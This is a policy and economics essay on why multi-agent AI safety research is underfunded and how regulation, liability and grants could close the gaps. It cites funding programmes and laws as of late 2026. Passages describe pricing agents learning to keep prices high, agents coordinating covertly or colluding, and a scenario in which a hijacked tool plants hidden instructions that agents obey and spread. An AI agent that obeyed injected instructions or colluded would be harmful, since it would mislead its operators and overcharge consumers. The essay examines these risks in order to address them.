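| Designing rules that protect outsiders | −1 | 11 | 4 |

*All amounts in millions of dollars.*

A firm that learns to make its own agents work together keeps most of the value, because customers buy more agents when teams of them perform well. It keeps less of the value of research on defences against manipulation. Customers will pay for an agent that resists manipulation, but a published defence also protects rivals' customers. Tests that mix agents from different firms help every firm whose agents interact with other firms' agents, so each firm gets only a small share of the value.

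A firm may gain almost nothing from measuring harm across a whole population. If many landlords' pricing agents together push up rents across a city, tenants and regulators would benefit from knowing it, but a firm that published the finding might be sued. Rules that protect outsiders can directly reduce a firm's profits. Paying a firm $4 million to design such rules would be unwise even if it accepted, because, unlike an independent researcher, it would still profit from designing them badly.

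Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how research could help a developer's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. They expected companies to want agents that interact well with other agents, which gives firms a reason to fund the research at the top of the table. Firms have less reason to fund the research at the bottom, because when a failure arises between several developers' systems, it may not be obvious whom to blame. The developers' reputations then suffer less, and regulators find it harder to write effective rules. Developers may also have to test their systems together, which could raise antitrust concerns or expose trade secrets.

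### What the counts of papers measure

Delaney and colleagues also collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to the category that fitted it best.

| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Making better use of human feedback | 31 |
| Understanding models' internal workings | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
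| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Five other categories with at least one paper, combined | 11 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |

The count of zero overstates how neglected this research is. The search looked for particular words in titles and counted a paper only if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked there. It therefore missed relevant work by Google DeepMind, including Melting Pot, a set of tests of how agents cooperate. The count also leaves out unpublished research and is out of date. Google DeepMind has since published proposals for governing networks of agents, Microsoft researchers have built a simulated marketplace, and Anthropic has let its employees' agents trade with one another.

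A more recent count, in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), found six papers on the collective safety of many AI systems, covering collusion, shared failures or poor coordination. The researchers started with 3,555 papers collected up to July 2025, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics, a field more concerned with present harms such as discrimination. An AI model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field or combined the two fields' concerns. The researchers looked for common themes only in the 163 papers that scored high enough on either measure, so the count leaves out any paper on collective safety that scored too low on both.

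The figure is therefore six out of 163, not six out of 3,555. A technical paper on collusion between agents that never mentioned AI ethics would be among the other 95 percent, whose themes nobody counted. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list collusion between agents as a concern found mostly in the safety papers. Their result is evidence that the two fields rarely overlap on this subject. That matters because research on protecting outsiders needs both safety researchers, who study how agents fail together, and ethics researchers, who have more experience of asking who bears the harm.

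*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) reviews 262 papers on checking whether AI agents work as they should, 47 of which concern several agents. Most of the 47 rely on benchmarks, which are standard tests run before deployment. Few study ways to monitor agents while they are running, and none presents an assurance case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. A company needs that kind of evidence to decide whether to let its agents deal with unfamiliar parties, and benchmarks alone don't provide it.

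AI safety research as a whole is also growing fast, so a small share of it can still be a lot of work. *Brainrot* (2026) counts more than 2,000 AI safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, up from about 600 in 2022. If multi-agent safety had stayed at 2 percent of the total, it would still have grown from about 12 papers to about 40.

Research on harm in actual use looks scarcer. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) searched generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 for topics such as medical use, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These topics appeared in 4 percent of papers from five leading companies and 6 percent of those from six American universities. The search relied on keywords and had no category for interacting agents, but the explanation Strauss and colleagues offer also applies to research on such agents.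 Companies hold the records of what their products do, and those records can reveal faults that would expose a company to lawsuits. Outsiders have reason to study the harm but lack the data. The problem is worse with interacting agents because even a willing company has only its own side of each interaction.

### Choosing what to fund

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) proposed a way for governments, charities and international organisations to choose among alignment projects. Alignment research usually makes AI systems both safer and more useful, and companies already have strong reasons to make their products useful. Public-interest funders should therefore favour projects that reduce large-scale risks a lot relative to how much they increase usefulness. Otherwise they may pay for work that companies would have done anyway.

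The framework also describes four ways a well-meant project can increase risk. It may speed up dangerous capabilities more than it improves safeguards. It may make a system seem safer than it is. It may help someone with bad aims control a powerful system. Or it may make a system just safe enough for a company to release but not safe enough for everyone else, a situation Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley".

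The last effect can be large. Suppose a developer would earn $50 million by releasing an agent, and customers would gain another $50 million. An accident would cost $1 billion, of which the developer would pay $200 million. The developer releases the agent if the chance of an accident is below 25 percent, but society benefits only if it is below 10 percent.

| Chance of an accident | Does the developer release the agent? | Expected effect on society |
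|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 0 |
| 20% | Yes | −100 |
| 5% | Yes | +50 |

*Effects in millions of dollars.*

A research project that cuts the risk of an accident from 30 to 20 percent leaves society $100 million worse off. If liability law made the developer pay $500 million for an accident, the developer would release the agent only when the risk was below 10 percent, and the same project would do no damage. The value of safety research can therefore depend on who pays for accidents.

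Guest and colleagues wrote mainly about aligning one system with its developer. They left out risks from the competitive settings in which AI is used, though they expected much of their advice to apply there too. Their basic question, whether a project reduces harm and would otherwise go undone, still applies in 2026. Their ratio of risk reduction to usefulness is less suitable, because it treats usefulness as a sign that some company will fund the work.

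Suppose two projects each cost $2 million and each prevent $3 million of harm to outsiders. The first makes one firm's agents $3 million more useful to that firm. The second improves how ten firms' agents deal with one another and is worth $600,000 to each firm, or $6 million in total. The ratio of harm prevented to usefulness added favours the first project. But the firm would pay for that project itself, since it gains more than the project costs, while no single firm gains enough to pay for the second. For interacting agents, a funder should therefore ask how much of the benefit any single firm can keep. This change follows the framework's reasoning, since Guest and colleagues recommended the ratio mainly as a way to find neglected work.

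Their advice about bad aims also needs to go further, because it concentrates on keeping powerful systems away from malicious people, such as totalitarian rulers. A shop whose pricing agent learns to avoid price wars isn't malicious in that sense, and the agent may be perfectly aligned with the shop, but customers still pay more.

### Who pays now

The largest programme devoted to the problem is run by ARIA, a British government research agency, which has put nearly £50 million into helping agents deal with one another securely. In its programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), ARIA leaves it to industry to make agents capable and loyal, and concentrates on how agents negotiate and verify claims when their interests differ. This division of work is close to the one Critch predicted.

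ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for open-source tools and basic research, including funding for three research centres. ARIA is still accepting applications from companies, universities and charities.

The programme also includes a real counterpart to the ten firms' test facility, a physical site in the UK called the Arena. Agents there will run organisations in a small economy, making payments and selling real products. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA first planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects to open it in early 2027. ARIA argues that no single AI company or other profit-making organisation could run a neutral testing ground, because competitors would not trust it.

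The thesis proposes scoring agents mainly on whether they complete their tasks and respect their users' security rules. Two sellers' agents that secretly kept prices high could score well on both. To detect harm to outsiders, the Arena's designers will have to measure it separately, for example by recording what buyers pay.

In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, joined with ARIA, Google DeepMind and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences to offer up to $10 million for research on agents that different parties deploy. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* explains that market forces will solve some of the problems but that others will "fall through the gaps". Projects last one or two years and can receive up to $1 million each. The fund covers four areas:

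- realistic environments for testing agents from several organisations
- the behaviour of large networks of agents, including how they fail
- the reliability of systems for identity, reputation and commitments
- ways to monitor groups of agents and limit the harm they cause together

These areas closely match the kinds of research that a single firm would underfund. The fund is small, though, with enough for ten projects at $1 million each. That total is not much more than the roughly $7 million that OpenAI probably spent investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. The call lists three works as its inspiration, all from organisations behind the fund. This is natural in a young field, but it means a few people decide which research gaps are important.

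Other programmes are smaller or broader. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* describes one student who will study how agents coordinate covertly and another who will build decoy agents to test whether other agents will collude. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* invites projects on multi-agent security and offers grants typically of $10,000 to more than $300,000, with no fixed maximum. In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute launched £8.5 million in grants for systemic safety, which covers both AI models and the settings where they are used.

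Australia's government has so far paid for a list of open research problems, which costs less than the research itself. The list appears in the framework by Reid and colleagues, which carries the name of the country's AI Safety Institute. It covers each kind of deployment, with problems ranging from evaluating groups of agents to setting standards for their identity. The list is a public good because it helps every other funder avoid paying for duplicate work.

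### Will large developers pay for it themselves?

A very large developer may gain enough to act alone. Suppose one developer would receive $4 million of the test facility's $10 million benefit. It would build the facility for $3 million, and the other firms would benefit without paying. Google DeepMind's support for the joint fund fits this pattern. Its stake in the results will grow as more of its customers use agents.

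But a developer that pays also chooses what to study. Suppose a further $1 million would add tests of harm to bystanders, with a total benefit of $2 million. If the developer again received 40 percent of the benefit, it would gain only $800,000 and leave the tests out. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says that "no single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone" and asks independent researchers to help. Delaney and colleagues expected the subject to become more relevant to companies as they developed agents, but did not expect companies' incentives to shift strongly towards it, partly because it might remain unclear whom to blame for failures.

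### Will AI soon make the research cheap?

Guest and colleagues mention the argument that funders should wait, because future AI systems could do much of the work and researchers will know more about which systems are dangerous. If costs fall far enough, some public goods will no longer need public money, because a firm that would gain $1 million from a facility will build it alone once it costs less than that.

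Waiting has a cost too. Suppose the facility would save the ten firms a combined $2 million a year for five years. If they wait two years for AI to reduce its price from $3 million to $500,000, they spend $2.5 million less on construction but lose $4 million in benefits. After the wait, a single firm could expect $600,000 in benefits over the remaining three years, so it would be willing to build the facility alone.

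Waiting for research costs to fall is more attractive for work that is mostly reasoning, such as proving theorems about bargaining. It helps less with research that depends on rivals' agents or confidential records, because a cheaper researcher still needs permission to use them. A firm that would gain only $200,000 from a study of population-wide harm would still not fund it at a price of $500,000.

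### Does public money replace private money?

A grant achieves little if a firm would have done the same work without it. Suppose a charity can afford one of two projects. The first is worth $10 million, but there is a 60 percent chance that a firm would do it just as quickly without the grant. The second is worth $6 million, and that chance is only 10 percent. Funding the first adds $4 million of value on average, while funding the second adds $5.4 million.

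Funders can also ask applicants whether they would do the work without a grant. The Foresight Institute tells companies to be ready to explain why they need one. Companies have an incentive to say they would not do the work otherwise, so a funder should compare their answers with how much they would earn from the research.

A grant that replaces private research can still be useful if it requires publication and the company would have kept its findings secret, because other firms can then use them. ARIA expects most of the work it funds to be open source, so in this respect its grants are more useful than an equal amount of private spending.

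### Could the research help agents collude?

ARIA acknowledges that teaching agents cryptography may allow some of them to "collude and cartelise against humans". A commitment that no agent can break would let four companies limit their use of a shared database, but the same kind of commitment would let four sellers keep their prices high. Experiments have already found that pricing agents can avoid competition without cryptographic tools, so adding them could make high prices last longer or spread to markets with more sellers.

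Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some findings only with people who work on safeguards, when publishing them would also help people create dangerous systems. They also say that secrecy will often be the wrong choice because it makes research harder to check and build on. Secrecy also loses much of the benefit that justified public funding. ARIA's compromise is to publish results by default after 60 days, with a procedure for withholding details of security weaknesses. This gives firms time to fix a software flaw, but it doesn't help with a method of collusion that works as its designers intended.

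A funder can instead pay for research on detection alongside research on cooperation. It could require anyone who builds a commitment tool to show how an outside inspector could discover what the agents had agreed. Sellers would have no reason to add that feature themselves, because it protects their customers rather than them.

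## Regulation matched to each kind of gap

A published test for collusion protects buyers only if somebody uses it, and a seller that profits from high prices has no reason to. A government can require firms to act when neither customers nor courts give them enough reason to. It has several instruments, and each addresses a different kind of gap.

| Gap | Instrument | How it helps | What can defeat it |
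|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers cannot see how safe a product is | Compulsory testing and disclosure | Buyers can choose careful sellers | Tests that do not resemble actual use |
| A firm's risk depends on its partners' precautions | Minimum standard | Each firm can count on the others to take care | A badly chosen minimum |
| Agents overuse a shared resource | Charge or limit | Users take account of the cost to others | Agents that can get around the controls on access |
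| Firms release products early for fear of rivals | Common waiting period or safety threshold | No firm loses customers by testing | Rivals outside the rule |
| Nobody can tell whose agent caused a harm | Agent identification and incident reporting | Victims can find the responsible firm, and other firms can learn | Unregistered agents and concealed incidents |

### Testing and minimum standards

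If every seller has to publish results from the same test, buyers can compare products they could not have judged by themselves. This is harder for interacting agents, because the results depend on which other agents take part. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes a test in a marketplace with a handful of other agents. Six months later, it may be competing with dozens of agents that use different strategies. Because no company can accurately simulate its rivals' agents, Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations sharing a marketplace agree to compulsory joint tests. A regulator could impose these tests where the organisations will not agree.

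A minimum standard suits risks that depend on other firms' precautions. In the earlier network of 21 unprotected firms, a rule requiring security would cut each firm's expected cost from about $903,000 a year to $190,000. The rule would also be easy to enforce, because a firm whose partners are all protected saves $10,000 by staying protected. If security cost $250,000, the rule would still save each firm about $653,000. But any firm could gain $50,000 by secretly breaking it, so the regulator would have to keep checking.

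An example from Reid and colleagues suggests what a standard for marketplaces might contain. A company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The marketplace could prevent this by making agents confirm their authority before they commit, and by giving both companies time to cancel.

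### Charges, limits and waiting periods

A database owner can charge for queries or limit them without a regulator's help. Regulation is more useful where an owner has no competitors, or where agents crowd a public service, such as a city's system for booking driving tests.

The choice between a charge and a limit depends on what the regulator knows. The four companies that shared a database did best with 50 queries a minute in total, which a charge of 37.5 cents per query or a limit of 50 would achieve. Suppose demand is higher than expected, so that each query is worth 120 − *Q* cents instead of 100 − *Q*, where *Q* is the total number of queries a minute. The best total is then 60, but the charge leads to 66 and the limit holds the total at 50. The charge loses 1 percent of the best joint value and the limit about 3 percent. But if the database crashes above 60 queries a minute, only the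 limit prevents the crash. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed this trade-off in 1974.

Races require a rule that binds every competitor at once. In the earlier example of two developers, either could gain $22 million by skipping three months of testing, so the expected penalty has to be larger than that. If the regulator catches half of all violations, the fine must exceed $44 million.

A fixed waiting period is easy to check, but it delays safe and unsafe models equally. A safety threshold lets a careful developer release its model sooner, provided someone can write a good test. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) argues that governments should be required to test the most advanced models before release.

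Somebody must also decide which models the rule covers. A US executive order of June 2026 creates a classified benchmarking process to identify "covered frontier models", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Secrecy makes it harder for developers to design a model that falls just below the threshold, but also harder for them to plan. A threshold for single models can still miss dangers that arise when many ordinary agents act together.

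### Identifying agents and reporting incidents

Identification makes other remedies work better. In the earlier liability example, victims had a 50 percent chance of proving whose agents had harmed them. Partly for that reason, the deployer expected to pay 30 percent of the damages, and it spent about $4,500 on care. If reliable identification raised the chance of proof to 90 percent, the deployer would expect to pay 54 percent and spend about $6,300.

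Payment companies already identify some agents. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop, its bank and the buyer's bank see that an agent made a purchase. Agents that post, search or make free reservations have no such system. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents.

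Incident reporting addresses harm that one firm could help others avoid. Suppose a deployer discovers a fault that would cost 20 other companies an average of $100,000 each. A warning would save them $2 million, but the bad publicity would cost the deployer $30,000, so it keeps quiet. If a regulator has a 10 percent chance of discovering a concealed incident, a fine above $300,000 would make reporting worthwhile. Letting firms report in confidence would reduce the fine needed, although customers would then learn less about the firm.

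### Gaps that nobody is in a position to close

A law can require agents to carry identification only if somebody issues it. Reid and colleagues identify several gaps like this, which neither a single organisation nor a voluntary coalition can close. They make no policy recommendations, and agent identity is the only gap for which they suggest who might act. The other entries in the last column of the table are inferences from what is missing.

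| Gap | What already exists | What is missing | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Technical standards for digital credentials | An issuer that everyone trusts | A standards body with government funding |
| Reputation | The necessary identity standards | Records that work across platforms and resist fake identities | Large platforms together, or a regulator that requires them to cooperate |
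| Emergency stops | Trading halts in financial markets | A way to halt agents on many platforms at once | A standards body to convene the operators, and legislators to protect them from lawsuits |
| Monitoring of whole populations of agents | Early research methods | An institution with access to the data | A public agency, or a body that operators fund jointly |
| Knowledge of incidents | Companies' internal records | A reason to share them | Regulators |
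| Harm from many reasonable actions | General legal principles | Agreement on how they apply | Courts and legislators |

The closest precedent for agent identity is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service that made encrypted connections nearly universal by automatically issuing free certificates to websites. A commercial platform can issue credentials to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to anyone else's, and no organisation has taken on issuing them across platforms. Credentials are also difficult to cancel when nobody stays in contact with everyone who might check them. Existing systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for long-running agents.

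Agents need identities before reputation records can work, because otherwise an agent could create many others to praise it. The records also have to correct for language models' tendency to give praise more weight than criticism when they pass on what they have heard about other agents.

Emergency stops are an even harder problem. In one of Reid and colleagues' scenarios, an attacker takes over a free online tool that many companies' agents use. The tool keeps returning correct data but adds hidden instructions, which some agents obey and others pass on in their summaries. Within hours, the instructions are running at dozens of organisations that have no dealings with one another. The tool's operator can shut it down, but no one can recall what it has already sent. An operator that halted other companies' business to limit the damage might also have to pay for the interruption.

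Reid and colleagues expect shared systems of this kind to be cheaper to build now than after many agents depend on something else, which gives governments a reason to fund identity systems and emergency stops early.

### Can a weak rule make products less safe?

Minimum standards seem to carry little risk if they are modest. Two economic models disagree about this.

Suppose a developer builds a general model and a specialist company adapts it for hospitals. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule for the specialist can make the finished product less safe. In the paper's main numerical example, restated here in dollars, each point of safety in the finished product earns $10,000, which the two firms split equally. Adding *y* points costs a firm $100 × *y*², so each further point costs more than the last. The developer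 adds its points first, and then the specialist adds its own.

Without a rule, each firm adds points until the next one would cost it $5,000, which is its half of the revenue from that point. Both stop at 25, so the product has 50 points. Suppose a rule then requires the specialist to make sure the product has at least 40, which it already exceeds. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist has to supply all 40 points, and the developer earns $200,000 at no cost instead of $187,500 after costs. The developer therefore adds nothing, and safety falls from 50 points to 40.

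| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer gains | Specialist gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $187,500 | $187,500 |
| Finished product must reach 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Developer must reach 50, finished product 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

In this example, a minimum below 37.5 points changes nothing, one between 37.5 and 50 reduces safety, and one above 50 increases it. Well-chosen rules for both firms leave both better off than no rule. The firms could not get the same result with a promise, because once the developer had added its 50 points, the specialist would earn more by adding 25 than 50.

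Tsoy finds no such backfiring in a model of travel agencies and their AI supplier. In the earlier example, each agency wanted a safety level of 100 and bought whatever the developer did not supply. A rule requiring a level of 80 has no effect, because the agencies would reach 100 anyway and the developer has no extra work to shift onto them.

The models differ mainly in how the second firm responds when the developer does less. For the specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model, every point earns the same amount, and the cost of the next one depends only on how many it has added itself, so it adds 25 points whatever it receives. Without a rule, a developer that does less ends up with a less safe product that earns less, and the rule reduces this loss. For the agencies in Tsoy's model, every data point costs the same but is worth less as the total grows, so they make up the whole shortfall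 even without a rule.

Whether a developer cuts its effort in response to a rule also depends on when the firms agree on payment. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms settle how to share the revenue before either invests. In Tsoy's model, they bargain after the developer has invested, so a developer that leaves more work to its customers has to charge them less. The developer therefore does not cut its effort in Tsoy's model, even when the rule is strict enough to bind.

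Which model is more realistic depends on how easily deployers can replace the developer's work. A travel agency can add its own examples of correct advice about cancellations. Making an AI model resist hidden instructions would be much harder for the agency if the developer had not already done so. A weak rule that applies only to deployers is riskier in that case. In both models, a minimum that applies only to the developer does not make the finished product less safe, as long as the firms stay in business.

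In both models, strict rules can also drive firms out. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the two firms abandon the product if the minimum for the finished product exceeds about 237 points, even counting what they earn from its performance. In the example based on Tsoy's model, an agency spent $400 on data and lost $1,000 to accidents. If a rule required a safety level of 1,000 and the developer did no more than before, the agency would spend $9,400 on data and still lose $100 to accidents, so an agency that saved only $5,000 by using AI would stop using it.

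A subsidy avoids this problem, although taxpayers have to fund it. If the government paid half the cost of the agencies' safety data, the level each agency wanted would rise from 100 to about 141. Neither model includes interactions between different deployers' agents, and these interactions could make the right minimum higher than either model implies.

### Private regulators that compete

A government may know what result it wants without knowing how firms should achieve it. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, propose a way to separate the two tasks:

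1. The government sets the outcomes that firms must achieve.
2. It licenses several private regulators in each field.
3. Each firm buys supervision from one of them and follows its technical rules.
4. The government measures the outcomes and withdraws the licence of a regulator that falls short.

For example, a government might require booking services to leave no more than 2 percent of restaurant reservations unused. One private regulator might limit the number of reservations per user, and another might require deposits. If deposits worked better or cost less, more booking services would choose the regulator that required them, and this competition would reveal information that the government lacks.

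But firms may prefer a regulator that asks little of them, which tempts private regulators to be lenient, just as a tester is tempted when the companies it tests pay it. If leniency would attract $5 million a year in extra business and losing the licence would cost $20 million, the government needs more than a 25 percent chance of catching a lenient regulator each year to make leniency unprofitable. Credit-rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when the issuers of mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities.

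*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) accepts that governments need enough expertise to judge the results, and that the threat to withdraw a regulator's licence must be realistic, which it hardly is if only two organisations understand the most advanced models. The system also works better for frequent outcomes, such as unused reservations, than for rare disasters, because a lenient regulator may go years without a disaster.

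Regulators can also miss harm that arises when their clients interact with other regulators' clients. If two sellers' pricing agents learn to avoid a price war, for example, each seller's regulator may see nothing wrong with its own client. The government would have to measure prices across the whole market and then decide which regulator had failed.

### What binds firms in December 2026

Few existing rules deal directly with what happens between different parties' agents.

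| Measure | Binding? | Does it cover dealings between different parties' agents? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Only in part, through controls against hacking |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in stages | Mostly indirectly, through duties to assess risks |
| California and New York laws on advanced AI | Yes, New York's from January 2027 | Only if the harm is severe |
| California and New York laws on pricing software | Yes | Yes, for some shared pricing software |
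| US and Singaporean work on agent standards | No | Yes, in part |

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give staff enough power to stop models from hacking, and submit to outside audits. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

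The companies have since agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

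Outside audits could help with hidden quality, but no date has been agreed for publishing the results. The Accord does less about the race between developers, because each company sets its own standard and so has little assurance that its rivals will be equally careful. It also leaves out most deployers and marketplaces. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the agreement legal force, while Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

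The EU's AI Act is law, but important parts do not apply yet. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine them. The duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to begin that month too. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules. The Act also requires companies to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but it does not require companies to tell another company's agent whom their own agent represents.

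California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. It focuses on catastrophic risk, so a booking system clogged by agents would not count as a critical incident. Pricing laws are more relevant to interacting agents. New York bars landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates them, and California bans shared pricing algorithms when firms use them as part of an agreement to restrain trade. Agents that independently learn to avoid price wars may still fall outside both pricing laws.

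Singapore published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, and in February the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on agents' security, identity and ability to work together. These efforts could supply the common rules that an identity system needs, but they do not create a trusted issuer or require anyone to use one.

### When regulation does more harm than good

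The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, wrote in 2026 that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America" (CGTN, 2026). Even a well-intentioned regulator can make matters worse if it knows too little.

The deployer in the earlier example, which bore a quarter of the harm from its agents, spent $4,000 on care, when $9,000 would have been best for society. Requiring it to spend any amount between $4,000 and $19,000 would be an improvement. A stricter rule would be worse than none, because the extra care would cost more than it saved. If the deployer bore only 4 percent of the harm, it would spend $1,000, and any requirement above that and below $49,000 would be an improvement. A regulator's lack of information is therefore a strong argument against regulating harms that firms mostly bear themselves, but a much weaker one when nearly all the harm falls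 on others.

Regulators can learn by consulting the firms they supervise, but this makes it easier for those firms to shape the rules in their own favour, a problem called *regulatory capture*. Microsoft wants governments to keep authority over the requirements but build on practices that industry has already developed. That would save time, but a developer has reason to recommend tests that its own models pass. Secrecy makes such influence harder to detect. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many details of the US process for advanced AI remain confidential.

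Laws also become outdated quickly. Duball reports that the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, described proposals from the chamber's AI task force as "rendered obsolete". The task force had published them less than two years earlier. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk uses will take effect more than six years after the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. A legislature can write lasting goals into law and let an agency update the technical details, but that gives more power to an agency that firms may have captured.

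Audits and paperwork, like compulsory financial guarantees, cost small firms more per customer than large ones, so they can protect established companies from competition. Exempting small firms works badly for weakest-party risks, where one careless firm can leak every partner's secrets. There, a government could pay for small firms' checks instead. Voluntary rules avoid some of these costs, which is one reason the Accord appeals to opponents of regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the Accord a positive step in many ways, though one that leaves questions open.

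Firms may also move abroad or lose business to foreign rivals. If a rule made only one of the two developers test its model, that developer would earn $48 million and its rival $119 million, and the rival's product would be no safer. A country can limit this by regulating all products sold there, wherever they are built. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. This approach is harder to apply to an agent on the open web, whose owner may have no office, customers or property in the country where the agent causes harm.
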